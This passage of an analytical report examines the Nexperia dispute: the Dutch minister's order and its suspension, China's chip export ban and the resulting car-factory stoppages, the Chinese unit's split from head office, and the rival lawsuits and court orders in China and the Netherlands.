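In October, however, the court cited the order to explain why it could not wait for a hearing, by Hennis's account. The order seems to have affected how quickly the judges acted, though not necessarily what they thought of Zhang's conduct. Their plan to let Nexperia, Zhang and the minister look for a solution in secret also suggests that they saw the minister as part of the dispute.

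Government policy also influenced the substance of the case. One of the court's two grounds in October was that Nexperia had broken its promises to the state, and in February the court again mentioned abandoned agreements with the ministry. A company can have good commercial reasons to keep such promises, especially if it might lose access to the American market by breaking them. But Nexperia would not have made them without its talks with the ministry, which took place largely because Western governments distrusted its Chinese owner.

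The judges therefore appear to have made their own decision, but in a situation that the Dutch and American governments had helped to create. No published evidence shows that Karremans arranged the petition or told the court what to do. Wingtech's claim that the two interventions were a single campaign goes too far, although they were connected by more than happening in the same week.

The MP Grinwis argued that the court had in effect carried out Minister Karremans's order by suspending Zhang, and asked why the minister had not suspended the order immediately. One answer is that the court protects Nexperia's interests, which may differ from Europe's. If the new managers had decided that closing a European factory was good for the company, the court's measures would not have stopped them, but the order would have required them to ask the minister first.

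## China's export ban and the suspension of the order

On 4 October 2025, four days after Karremans gave his order, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting certain chips. Before the end of the month, Honda had stopped production at a car factory in Mexico because it lacked the chips. Exports picked up again in November, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order. He later told parliament that he would not have done so if China had not moved first.

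### What China restricted

Outsiders know the measure mainly from Nexperia, which said the notice prohibited its Chinese unit and that unit's subcontractors from exporting "specific finished components and sub-assemblies" made in China. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a database entry that relies on Nexperia's press release, calls the products "unspecified". Caixin Global's *China hits Nexperia with export curbs after Netherlands freezes assets* (2025) mentions distributors instead of subcontractors, perhaps only because of a difference in translation. Covering subcontractors matters more than covering distributors, because otherwise Nexperia could have sent its wafers to another Chinese packaging firm and exported the chips from there.

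The legal form of the export restriction is also a little unclear. Nexperia described a prohibition, but Karremans wrote in his letter of 19 November for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs that, according to China, Nexperia's Chinese sites needed a licence to deliver to customers. The restriction may have been a licence requirement from the start, with the Chinese ministry at first granting no licences, or it may have begun as a ban and become a licence requirement later. Global Trade Alert records the second sequence, with a ban that ended on 1 November and a licence requirement still in force.

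The difference between an export ban and a licence requirement did not matter to a customer waiting for chips in October. It mattered more afterwards, because a licence requirement can stay in place while exports resume. The Chinese ministry can then slow or stop deliveries again without announcing a new measure.

The export ban hurt Europe because Nexperia finishes most of its chips in China. A transistor made in Hamburg and packaged in Dongguan counts as a Chinese export when it is shipped back to a customer in Germany. In the December debate, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Karremans said that 70 percent of this finishing work is done in China. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit gave Yicai Global the same figure, and since the two men are on opposite sides of the dispute, it is probably about right.

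Dongguan's 70 percent share of Nexperia's usual 110 billion pieces a year is about 1.5 billion pieces a week. Some went to customers in China, whom the export ban did not affect. The other Asian plants kept working normally, but they would have had to more than triple their output to replace Dongguan's. Nexperia said in November that it would add capacity at its other sites in phases over 2026. In the meantime, it offered to sell wafers directly to customers, who would have needed to find someone to package them.

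### Why two-cent parts stopped car factories

A modern car contains hundreds of simple chips, spread over the control units for parts such as its brakes, windows, lights and airbags. Carmakers mostly buy these units complete from suppliers such as Bosch, which buy the chips and solder them onto circuit boards with many other parts. If one type of transistor is missing, whatever its price, the supplier cannot finish the board, and without the board the carmaker cannot finish the car.

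Other companies make similar chips, but a supplier cannot switch to them immediately. It has to test the replacement in the specific circuit under heat, cold and vibration, and often needs the carmaker's approval as well. The European carmakers' association ACEA warned on 16 October that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take several months, while existing stocks would last only a few weeks. Nexperia had told its customers on 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries. According to SemiMedia's *Nexperia faces supply challenges as China export restriction takes effect* (2025), Nexperia called the ban force majeure, an event outside a company's control that can excuse it from fulfilling its contracts.

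Carmakers had only small stocks of Nexperia chips. Larger stocks would have been inexpensive but hard to plan. At an average price of under two cents, even 500 chips cost less than $10, so a car company could have kept several months' supply for very little money. But Nexperia sells more than 15,000 different products, and a buyer needs enough of every type it uses. Many carmakers also did not know exactly which of their suppliers' parts contained Nexperia chips.

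ACEA's estimate of a few weeks was accurate. Honda stopped production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban, and reduced output in the United States and Canada. It expected to build about 110,000 fewer vehicles and lose about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in profit, equal to almost half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Nissan cut production of its Rogue model in Japan by about 900 vehicles in November. In Germany, Bosch put workers at its Salzgitter plant on short time.

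Although the ban was aimed at one European company, the damage was worldwide. CMS describes it as a ban on exports to the Netherlands, but Honda's losses in North America show that it also hurt factories in countries that had nothing to do with the Dutch order.

Shortages of this kind also raise prices. A manufacturer that needs a two-cent diode to finish a €30,000 car would pay two euros for it, a hundred times the normal price. But higher prices mainly determine who gets the remaining chips. They do not lift an export ban or make a supplier's tests of a replacement much faster.

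The shortage outlasted the strict phase of the ban. Honda stopped factories in Japan and China around the New Year, two months after exports had restarted. By March 2026, according to CMS, carmakers had found solutions. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, reports that the Chinese unit delivered more than 40 billion chips in the eleven months to August 2026. The figure comes from the unit itself, whose managers wanted to show how well they were doing, yet it is only a little over half of what Dongguan would have delivered in that time at the old rate.

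### Did the ministry foresee the ban?

Karremans's officials had thought other reactions more likely than a Chinese export ban. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published, he added that they had taken the possible scenarios into account when designing the order.

An MP complained in the same exchange that the ministry's published decision memo did not cover the economic and legal risks. This makes it hard to tell how seriously officials took the possibility of a ban.

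The Dutch government tried to prevent a strong reaction. Karremans told MPs that the Dutch ambassador had gone straight to the Chinese commerce ministry to explain that the measure was directed at a chief executive's conduct and not at China. The explanation evidently failed, which is not very surprising, since the chief executive, Zhang, was also Wingtech's founder and the American affiliates rule had come out a day before the order.

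The MP Vermeer offered another reason for the misjudgement. He thought the Dutch government had weighed the economic interests on both sides, while Chinese leaders also cared about pride and their standing at home. The minister, Karremans, called this a fair point. When the MP Flach asked why China had reacted so fiercely, Karremans said he did not want to discuss it in public.

The ministry could have looked at who would suffer most from an export ban. China could stop most of Nexperia's finished chips from leaving the country within a day. Europe could stop sending wafers to the Chinese plants in return, but those plants had some in stock, and Chinese carmakers could still buy finished chips. The two sides depended on each other, as Karremans often said, but European customers would feel the effects sooner.

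### From the Trump-Xi meeting to the suspension

The Dutch government spent October trying to get exports restarted. According to its November statement, it was also working with the Chinese authorities to obtain an exemption for Nexperia from the American affiliates rule.

The breakthrough came in talks between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping on 30 October, at which the Netherlands was not present. On 1 November the United States announced that China would take steps to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. China's commerce ministry said the same day that it would consider companies' circumstances and exempt exports that met its criteria, according to the German broadcaster DW. Companies could now apply for exemptions, but the ministry had not published clear criteria.

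On 9 November the ministry went further and exempted chips for civilian use from the export curbs, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). The exemptions should cover nearly all of Nexperia's customers, since its chips mostly go into cars, household appliances and phones. Volkswagen's China chief said the company had received its first deliveries by then, according to TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use*.

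The exemptions were part of a larger truce. WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025) reports that China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 10 November the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, which gave China relief for Nexperia and many other Chinese-owned companies. The Dutch government could not have offered that relief.

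In mid-November a delegation of senior Dutch officials travelled to Beijing. Karremans told MPs that he had seen room to suspend the order and had sent the delegation with that message. He announced the suspension on 19 November and called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

The MP Van der Lee doubted that the Netherlands had much to do with this goodwill and asked whether it was simply the result of the deal between Trump and Xi. Karremans came close to conceding the point, replying that the deal had certainly helped but that nobody had formally explained China's decision. The sequence of events suggests that the American deal reopened exports, while the Dutch talks perhaps helped make the exemptions work in practice and keep them in place.

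### What remained of the order

Karremans's letter of 19 November gives several reasons for the suspension:

- China seemed to be letting companies from Europe and elsewhere export Nexperia chips, and he trusted that it would continue to do so for all countries.
- Suspending the order would help the talks about a long-term solution.
- Nexperia no longer showed any sign of the conduct that had prompted the order, or of any intention to resume it.
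- The court's measures strengthened his confidence that the public interest would not be at unacceptable risk, for as long as those measures lasted.

In his last reason, Karremans relied on the court's measures only while they remained in force, so he would have had grounds to reconsider if the Enterprise Chamber had given Wingtech its votes back. That possibility is probably also why he suspended the order instead of withdrawing it. He could have issued a new order in either case, but a suspended one looked simpler to revive and reminded Wingtech that he could do so.

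Nexperia's only remaining obligation was to inform the minister when it moved means of production or knowledge between its facilities. It no longer needed his permission, and the letter does not specify whether it had to tell him before or after the move. Read literally, the duty covered sending a machine from Hamburg to Malaysia, but not the alleged transfers to a company outside the Nexperia group that had alarmed him in September. He relied on the court-appointed officials to stop assets from leaving the group.

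*Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* (Saha, 2025) also reports that the order had a one-year term. That term ended on 30 September 2026. The ministry is not known to have announced that it extended, revived or formally withdrew the order, so the order's status is uncertain. It most likely expired, but if the suspension paused the term, more than ten months would remain. If the duty to report transfers depends on the order, its status is uncertain too.

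The answer may not matter much in practice, since the Act does not forbid a minister from issuing a second order. But Nexperia's managers and potential investors would still benefit from knowing whether the company has to report its transfers, and the ministry could easily tell them.

### Why did Karremans suspend the order?

Critics saw the suspension as a retreat under Chinese pressure, and the timing supports them. Factories had stopped, Dutch officials were in Beijing the same week, and nothing about Zhang's position had changed since early October. Karremans told MPs that he would not have suspended the order without China's gesture, and that there was no other substantive reason. He explained that one government had taken a step and expected the other to take one in return.

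This is much blunter than his letter two weeks earlier, which listed several reasons. Both accounts can be true if China's gesture prompted the decision and the other reasons persuaded him that it was safe. He said more or less this later in the debate, explaining that the court had removed the immediate threat, so he considered it responsible to make the gesture.

Calling the suspension a retreat overstates what the Dutch minister conceded. China had begun to approve exports before he suspended the order, so he did not give way while exports were blocked. He also gave up little, because the court's ruling kept Zhang suspended and Wingtech without its votes. The Chinese commerce ministry welcomed the suspension as a first step in the right direction but complained that the ruling still stood.

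Another possible explanation is that the order had achieved its purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with Karremans keeping the option of reviving it and still requiring Nexperia to report to him. He also wrote in his letter that protecting the public interest was as important and relevant as before. The explanation does have some support. Karremans told MPs that the order had prevented Europe from becoming completely dependent on suppliers elsewhere for these chips. The European factories were still open, and he saw no sign of further transfers.

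Whether the intervention succeeded also depends on what Karremans was trying to protect. The order and the court together seem to have protected the European factories so far, but the result is much worse if the aim was to preserve mutual dependence between Europe and China. The MP Dassen asked whether the intervention had taught China to end its dependence on European wafers as quickly as possible. Karremans answered that the Chinese factories would have come anyway, and faster, if Zhang had been able to move Nexperia's knowledge and machines there. By August 2026, within a year of the order, the Chinese unit claimed that it was close to making its chips entirely from local supplies. It is impossible to know whether it would have reached this point sooner without the order.

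The remaining explanation is that the court had made the order unnecessary. Several MPs thought so and asked why Karremans had not suspended it in October. He replied that the directors could withdraw their case and that the judges looked only at the company's interest, which were also his reasons for not waiting for the court in September. He added that the Chinese unit's break with head office had changed the situation.

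These were reasonable arguments for keeping the order in October, but they applied just as much on 19 November. The difference was that China was allowing chip exports again. Karremans could therefore safely suspend the order because of the court's measures, but Chinese pressure explains the timing.

Dassen suggested that an earlier suspension might have avoided the escalation. Karremans disagreed, saying that the conflict had already started by the time the court ruled. The export ban did come three days before the ruling of 7 October. An earlier suspension might still have shortened the shortage, but suspending the order alone would probably not have been enough, because China also objected to the court's measures and had American restrictions to bargain over.

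### Who was to blame for the shortage?

The Chinese government said the Dutch government had thrown the global supply chain into disorder by interfering improperly in a company's internal affairs, and called its use of the Act unlawful. 任 gives a similar account, in which a Dutch stop on wafer deliveries followed the intervention a few weeks later. John Chang, the head of the Chinese unit, recalled having orders and customers but "no material" to work with.

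The wafer dispute made the shortage worse, but it cannot have started it. Nexperia says it supplied wafers directly throughout October, when the Chinese restrictions already applied. In November it estimated that the Chinese plants had enough wafers and finished products for several months, though it had an obvious interest in a high estimate. But even by the Chinese account, wafer deliveries stopped weeks after the Dutch intervention, whereas the export ban took effect four days after it and kept finished chips from leaving the country.

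Most Western accounts, including Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025) and CMS's, call the ban retaliation. That is a natural conclusion, though Karremans questioned whether the order caused everything that followed. The American affiliates rule and Zhang's suspension also gave the Chinese government reason to be angry that week. Nobody outside that government can say with certainty which of the three provocations led to the ban, or whether all of them did.

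Beijing's argument still has some force. Karremans knew that most of Nexperia's chips passed through China, and he put other countries' factories at risk without asking their governments. His order caused all or much of the conflict, and without it China would probably not have banned these exports in October 2025. But the Chinese government caused the shortage by choosing a response that stopped ordinary trade with customers who had no part in the dispute. It could have protested, sued or restricted something that mattered mainly to the Netherlands.

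In an interview *The Guardian* published shortly before the suspension, Karremans said, "I would do it all again," which made his position harder to defend. MPs repeatedly quoted the remark back to him, and Grinwis called it oil on the fire. Kops reported that people in China were calling the minister a dead duck with a hard beak.

The minister told parliament that he was very unhappy with how the interview had turned out. He said he had given it to correct false reports that the Netherlands could simply take companies from their owners, and that the journalist had picked a few sentences from a 90-minute conversation. He explained that he had meant he would act again if he saw crucial knowledge and production leaving Europe and had the means to stop it, and said he still broadly stood by that.

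On that reading the remark is defensible, because it concerns only the decision to intervene, not what the minister did afterwards. He acknowledged in the same debate that he could have handled some things differently. But when the MP Oualhadj asked whether, with hindsight, he would again leave European partners out beforehand, he found it difficult to say. That question was more useful than asking whether he would do it all again, because the decision to intervene could have been right even if he prepared badly for the response.

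After the suspension, Karremans tried to get Nexperia's head office and its Chinese unit to talk to each other. He wanted the Chinese unit to guarantee payment for European wafers and head office to guarantee their delivery. He had planned to join a Dutch trade mission to China in December but postponed the trip because he could not meet his Chinese counterparts. Kops suggested that they had brushed him off, which Karremans denied.

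In February 2026 China again called on the Netherlands to create favourable conditions for settling the dispute. In July, according to 任, the two governments agreed to help the companies resolve it through consultations. By then the governments had eased or suspended most of their measures, but neither could make Nexperia's Dutch managers and its Chinese unit work together again.

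## The split with the Chinese factories and the lawsuits in two countries

Nexperia B.V., the operating company in Nijmegen, still legally owns its Chinese subsidiaries, but since October 2025 it has been unable to give them orders, collect money from them or see their books. Their local managers sided with Wingtech and controlled what a company in China needs to operate. Each half of the company has been building a supply chain that doesn't depend on the other, and the two sides are suing each other in China and the Netherlands.

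### Staff, seals and bank accounts

On Saturday 18 October 2025, eleven days after the Enterprise Chamber confirmed Zhang's suspension, the Chinese unit told its staff in a letter published on WeChat to follow local management. They could refuse outside instructions that the Chinese company's legal representative had not approved, even those sent through Outlook or Teams, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. The letter covered the Dongguan plant and branches in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuxi. Management called the unit "independent" and said the local company paid the staff's wages, according to China Economic Review's *Nexperia China tells employees to ignore orders from Dutch head office*.

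Employees in Dongguan probably did not find it hard to side with the local managers, who paid their wages and promised that refusing foreign instructions would not count as misconduct. Head office could do little to reward or punish them.

Every Chinese company registers one person as its legal representative, whose acts bind the company. It also has official seals, which usually count for more than a signature on a contract or bank form. Whoever holds the seals can sign contracts and open accounts in the company's name. Nexperia accused the Chinese managers of taking the seals without cause, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. If that is right, head office lost both its authority over the Dongguan plant and the income from the plant's customers.

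A shareholder can normally replace a subsidiary's legal representative. If the old one refuses to leave or hand over the company seals, the shareholder usually needs a local court to enforce the change. Nexperia would have had to ask a Chinese court, which was unlikely to help managers whom a Dutch court had protected against their Chinese owner.

The computer systems took longer to separate. In October 2025 Nexperia denied online claims that it had stopped paying Chinese employees and cut off their access to its systems, as reported in TechNode's *Nexperia denies allegations of halting salary payments and cutting off China operations* (2025). The Chinese units lost their user accounts in March 2026, according to Wingtech's disclosures, summarised in 黄's *\*ST闻泰重大诉讼新进展！法院裁定冻结安世方5家公司股权，保全金额达21.39亿元* (2026). Head office presumably blocked the accounts, since it ran the group's systems. The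 Chinese units kept the factories going and installed new business software, whose data they hold themselves. They also set up their own electronic links for orders from large customers.

By October 2026, head office could not get the financial data it wanted from its own subsidiaries. It said it had given Wingtech and its auditor extensive information but had received no substantive response to its own requests, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

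### Why the wafers stopped

On 29 October 2025 Nexperia announced that it had suspended direct wafer deliveries to Dongguan because the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. The unit denied this in a notice to customers, reproduced in *安世中国:已建立充足的成品与在制品库存* (归泷, 2025). The unit said that the deliveries had stopped on 26 October and that head office owed the Dongguan plant more than CNY 1 billion (about $140 million).

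Both complaints could be true. The Dongguan factory received wafers from Europe and sent finished chips back to the group, so each side would normally have owed the other money. Once they stopped trusting each other, each had a reason to hold back payment. Outsiders would need both sides' accounts to tell who owed more.

Nexperia said it could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of anything Dongguan had delivered since 13 October, which gave it a further reason to stop. A faulty Nexperia-branded chip in a car's brakes could lead to an expensive recall.

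In its notice, the Chinese unit assured customers that it had enough finished and half-finished products to fill orders until the end of the year or longer. It had a motive to overstate its stock, but its figure roughly matches head office's estimate of several months' stock, so the wafer stop probably had little effect on deliveries before the new year.

In the meantime, customers could buy wafers directly from Nexperia and have them shipped to the Dongguan plant or another packaging firm. They would pay separately for the packaging, so neither half of Nexperia had to trust the other to pay.

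This arrangement required a lot of work for parts that cost two cents. A supplier of window controls, for example, would have to organise a stage of chip production it had never dealt with before. If the chips failed, the wafer maker and the packager could each blame the other. Large buyers could manage the arrangement more easily than small ones, and Nexperia itself called it a workaround.

By May 2026, head office was relying more on its other plants. It told customers that supply of many products was back to normal and that the rest should follow during the year, according to Nexperia's *Company message* (2026).

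### Who broke with whom?

In May 2026 Nexperia's head office added to its earlier accusations against the Chinese managers, saying they had refused wafers on normal commercial terms and reallocated products held in stock (Nexperia 2026). Wingtech blames head office. On 28 November 2025, replying to an open letter Nexperia had sent the Chinese managers the day before, it accused head office of evading responsibility and said that restoring Wingtech's lawful control was the key to ending the supply problems, according to 爱集微's *闻泰科技最新声明*.

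The dates are evidence against part of Wingtech's account. Eight days before the wafer supply stopped, the Chinese unit told its staff that they could ignore head office. The stoppage therefore cannot have caused the split, though it probably made the split much harder to repair.

But by then the court had suspended Zhang and taken away Wingtech's votes, so the Chinese managers could say that they were staying loyal to the company's owner and that it was head office that had changed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dates the rift to after its measures. Most plausibly, the Chinese unit broke away first, in response to a change of control that Wingtech considered illegitimate. This helps explain the unit's conduct but does not fully excuse it, since a subsidiary's managers normally have no authority to decide which court rulings bind their parent company.

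Since then, both sides have spent money on operating separately. In August 2026 the head of the Chinese unit announced that it was mass-producing chips on 12-inch wafers, less than eleven months after the cutoff, as the China Daily journalist Zhang (2026) reported in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*. A 12-inch wafer yields more chips at once because it has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, a common size for simple chips. If the announcement is accurate, the unit has replaced the missing wafers and also moved to a size that could make its chips cheaper. Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, described the Chinese unit as accelerating its separation from the European factories.

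### What the split cost

Accounting rules generally require a parent company to include in its accounts the subsidiaries it controls, and ownership alone is not enough. Nexperia therefore removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025. That date was more than two weeks before the letter to staff, but it was convenient because it was the first day of a quarter.

The removal contributed to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq. The losses included $308.3 million for the removal itself and a $448 million write-down of goodwill, the part of a purchase price above the value of the identifiable assets. Other write-downs and exceptional items made up the remaining roughly $424 million.

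| Company and period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, 2025 | $2.04 billion | Down 1% | Operating income of $414 million before one-off losses of $1.18 billion |
| Wingtech, 2025 | CNY 31.3 billion | Down 58% | Net loss of CNY 8.7 billion |
| Wingtech, January to June 2026 | CNY 1.5 billion | Down 94% | Net loss of CNY 406 million |
| Wingtech, January to September 2026 | CNY 2.1 billion | Down 93% | Net loss of CNY 623 million |

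Nexperia still generated $444 million in net cash from operations. Its revenue was steady, but the Chinese subsidiaries were part of the group for nine months of 2025, so the 2026 results will be a better test of how it does without them.

Wingtech's figures are much worse, but the dispute only partly explains them. The percentages in Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) imply that Wingtech's revenue fell by about CNY 43 billion in 2025. Nexperia's annual revenue is roughly CNY 15 billion, and Wingtech lost control of it only in the last quarter. Wingtech was also selling its smartphone assembly business that year, which accounts for much of the fall. The loss of Nexperia probably explains about a third of the drop in revenue in the first half of 2026.

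The effect on profit is clearer, since chips were the profitable part of Wingtech's business. Wingtech made a profit of CNY 1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and lost money in the same period of 2026. Its shares fell more than 70 percent between the start of 2026 and 16 November, according to Yicai Global. Its market value was then less than half of the CNY 30 billion it had paid for Nexperia.

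Wingtech could also lose its stock exchange listing. Its auditor declined to give an opinion on the 2025 accounts, and its shares have carried a delisting warning since 6 May 2026, as 黄 reported. The exchange may delist them if the problem remains in the 2026 accounts. Wingtech needs Nexperia's figures to satisfy an auditor, and Nexperia wants the Chinese subsidiaries' figures, so sharing information would seem to suit both. Nexperia says it put Wingtech's accounts ahead of its own, which is one reason it published its 2025 results almost eleven months after the end of the year.

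### Wingtech's lawsuit in Dongguan

The Intermediate People's Court of Dongguan accepted Wingtech's lawsuit on 22 May 2026. Wingtech and Yuching Holding are suing Nexperia B.V., its holding company, the equipment maker ITEC and the three managers who petitioned the Enterprise Chamber: Lichtenberg, Kempe and Tilger. They provisionally claim CNY 8 billion and want the defendants held jointly liable, which would let Wingtech collect the full sum from any of them.

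Wingtech alleges that the defendants carried out or helped enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The phrase comes from China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids people and organisations from implementing such measures against Chinese companies and lets the injured company sue for damages.

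This is a clever choice of legal ground because Wingtech has to show only that the Dutch measures were discriminatory and that the defendants helped to apply them. A manager in Nijmegen who obeys a Dutch court could therefore be liable in China for doing so. Wingtech does not have to show that the managers ran Nexperia badly, or that Zhang's dealings with the wafer maker WSS were proper.

Wingtech also asked the Chinese courts to undo its loss of control. According to Evertiq, it wants the Enterprise Chamber's investigation ended or, if the investigation continues, all the shares in Nexperia B.V. transferred to it free of charge. Wingtech already owns these shares indirectly, through a holding company whose shares the Dutch administrator votes. Direct ownership would remove Nexperia B.V. from the administrator's control.

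Wingtech's side also went to court in the Netherlands, where Yuching asked a court in Arnhem for permission to question senior Nexperia executives as witnesses. At the hearing on 29 May, Nexperia called the request a fishing expedition meant to put personal pressure on the executives, and argued that the Enterprise Chamber's investigators would cover the same subjects and people (Nexperia, 2026, published that day). Yuching had some reason to want its own evidence, since the investigators choose whom to question. But the CNY 8 billion lawsuit against three managers a week earlier had already put them under a great deal of pressure.

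At the end of August, Wingtech announced that the Dongguan court had frozen CNY 2.14 billion of assets, a little over a quarter of the sum claimed. The court froze Nexperia's holdings in four Chinese subsidiaries and ITEC's holding in another until August 2029. Such a freeze stops the owner from selling or transferring the shares, but the companies can keep operating.

Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze affected only companies it no longer controlled, and that Chinese courts often grant such orders without ruling on the merits. That fairly describes the freeze's immediate effect, but it may later make it harder for Nexperia to recover the subsidiaries or be paid for them. If Wingtech wins, it could ask the court to use the frozen shares to satisfy its claim. It could then become the direct legal owner of factories that, according to Nexperia's head office, it already controls.

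### Nexperia's $2 billion claim

Nexperia says that its Chinese unit has operated outside its authority and under Wingtech's control since October 2025. In an Amsterdam lawsuit that Wingtech disclosed on 4 November 2026, Nexperia accuses the defendants of setting up a competing supply chain in China after the split (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

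The $2 billion that Nexperia seeks is about a year's revenue and well above its one-off losses for 2025. Nexperia will have to show how much of its loss the defendants caused. China's export ban caused some of it, and Wingtech will surely argue that Nexperia's halt to wafer shipments did too. Nexperia can describe the Chinese unit's new wafer suppliers as part of a rival business built with Nexperia's technology, but the unit can answer that it needed another source of wafers.

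In both lawsuits, a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are claiming money from each other. If Wingtech paid Nexperia $2 billion, Nexperia would be worth about $2 billion more, and Wingtech would still own all of it. The payment would mainly move cash to managers whom Wingtech cannot dismiss. The claim would cost Wingtech much more if outside investors owned part of Nexperia. If Wingtech held only 48 percent, for example, it would get back 48 cents in value for each dollar it paid.

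### The rulings of November 2026

On 2 November courts in the two countries gave each side a temporary victory. The Dongguan court issued a conduct preservation order, the Chinese equivalent of an interim injunction. Wingtech could use it to stop Nexperia from selling patents or other assets and block the search for a long-term solution.

On the same day, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights, according to Evertiq. It is unclear whether that judgment was the Dongguan order or a separate one. Nexperia B.V. is the registered owner of all the group's intellectual property, including patents on products and manufacturing methods, and could try to use these rights to keep chips from the separated Chinese factories out of Europe.

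The Enterprise Chamber had already heard Nexperia's request for further measures on 30 October. On 11 November, it ruled that Wingtech's actions had undermined the court's earlier decisions and were meant to weaken the officials it had appointed, which it called an "abuse of law". It then gave Wingtech, Yuching, the Chinese unit, Zhang and several Wingtech leaders a list of required and prohibited actions.

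The penalties in the table come from Wingtech's stock exchange filing, which 陈 (2026) described in *安世跨境争端现追加禁令，罚金最高可达3亿欧元！\*ST闻泰明确不认可并将上诉*.

| Order | Penalty for a breach | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Let the officials approach investors, and do not negotiate with them without written consent | €5 million per breach and per day | €100 million |
| Withdraw the two claims in China within seven days | €5 million per day | €100 million |
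| Do not enforce the prohibited parts of the Dongguan order of 2 November | €5 million each time | €100 million |
| Do not obstruct partnerships, new capacity, patent licences, financing or asset sales | €5 million per day | €100 million |
| Attach the required documents to any new lawsuit against Nexperia or the officials | €1 million per breach | €10 million |

The separate caps add up to €410 million, but the court limited the total to €300 million, about a seventh of Wingtech's stock market value in mid-November. It also ordered Wingtech to respect the officials' work and not to do or say anything that undermines their position. 陈 lists no penalty specifically for that order. The order does not stop Wingtech from appealing to the Dutch Supreme Court.

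If the seven days for withdrawing the claims ended on 18 November and Wingtech did not withdraw them, the daily penalty of €5 million will reach its €100 million cap after 20 days, around 8 December. Sources differ on where the claims are pending. Evertiq refers to the lawsuit in Dongguan, while 陈 writes that Wingtech submitted the claims to the Guangdong High Court, one level up.

The money would go to Nexperia's holding company. As with the damages claim, Wingtech would be paying a company that it still owns but does not control.

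### Why the orders have little force abroad

A court can directly enforce its orders only in its own country. To enforce them elsewhere, the winning side needs help from the courts there, and no treaty obliges Dutch and Chinese courts to enforce each other's judgments. Temporary orders are especially hard to enforce abroad because courts usually require a final judgment first. A Chinese court would also have little reason to enforce a ruling that requires a Chinese company to drop its case in China.

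Wingtech calls the Dutch ruling a cross-border anti-suit injunction, a court order that forbids someone to pursue a lawsuit in another country. Such an order is addressed to the litigant rather than the foreign court, but its purpose is to stop the foreign case, so Wingtech's objection that the ruling shows little respect for Chinese courts has some merit. But Wingtech had asked a Chinese court to end a Dutch court's investigation of a Dutch company, which was at least as intrusive. Chinese courts have also issued anti-suit injunctions in patent disputes.

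Each court can still act against property within its reach. Other EU countries generally enforce Dutch judgments, so Nexperia could try to collect the penalties from anything Wingtech owns in the EU. Wingtech's most valuable known asset there is its shares in Nexperia. Seizing and selling those shares to pay a penalty would be very close to the expropriation Wingtech complains of, so the officials would probably treat it as a last resort.

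Chinese courts have power over Nexperia's holdings in China and patents registered there. Nexperia's head office had already lost control of the factories, so freezing its shares in them put little extra pressure on it. The patents may matter more, because Nexperia would need Chinese courts to stop its former subsidiaries from using its technology in China.

Both sides can also put pressure on third parties. Wingtech has warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law, according to Global Times. A carmaker or bank with large Chinese operations would have to take that warning seriously, though an investor with no business in China might not. The Dutch ruling bars Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's work with partners including Tata Electronics of India and the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor. The Enterprise Chamber can penalise Wingtech for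 interfering, but it cannot protect these companies from a lawsuit in Dongguan.

### The search for investors and the "Two Circles" proposal

The two sides have talked about a settlement for about a year without agreeing on where to start. In December 2025 Wingtech invited the officials, Guido Dierick and the share administrator Arnold Croiset van Uchelen, to discuss governance and ownership in China, as Saha (2025) reported in *Wingtech invites Nexperia custodians to China amid ongoing control dispute*. Wingtech wanted any solution to restore its control, while Nexperia wanted the Chinese units to accept its authority again, so each was asking the other to give up its main bargaining advantage at the outset.

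On 4 November 2026 Wingtech disclosed what it said was the officials' plan. According to Evertiq, which read the filing in machine translation, the officials had written to Wingtech proposing to restructure the ownership in the short term. Under their preferred option, called "Two Circles", Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest of Nexperia and Wingtech would hold a minority stake in it.

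Wingtech rejected the proposal as expropriation and as discrimination against Chinese investors, but said it remained open to talks. The officials replied that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential discussions. They denied that they wanted to expropriate Wingtech, were currently preparing to sell a majority stake, or were trying to divide Nexperia. They said Wingtech and the Chinese managers had already divided it.

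The officials did not mention "Two Circles" by name, and their denial is consistent with much of what Wingtech described. They could have proposed a preferred option without having decided on it or begun a sale. They also confirmed that they would ask investors about both majority and minority stakes. Wingtech may have exaggerated how far the plan had advanced, but probably did not invent it.

Whether such a plan would amount to expropriation depends largely on the price and on Wingtech's consent. The Enterprise Chamber cannot force Wingtech to sell its shares, but Nexperia could issue new ones, and the administrator has enough votes to approve this. Yuching owns all 100 existing shares of the holding company, so an investor would need 101 new shares to bring Yuching's stake below 50 percent, the threshold of the American affiliates rule.

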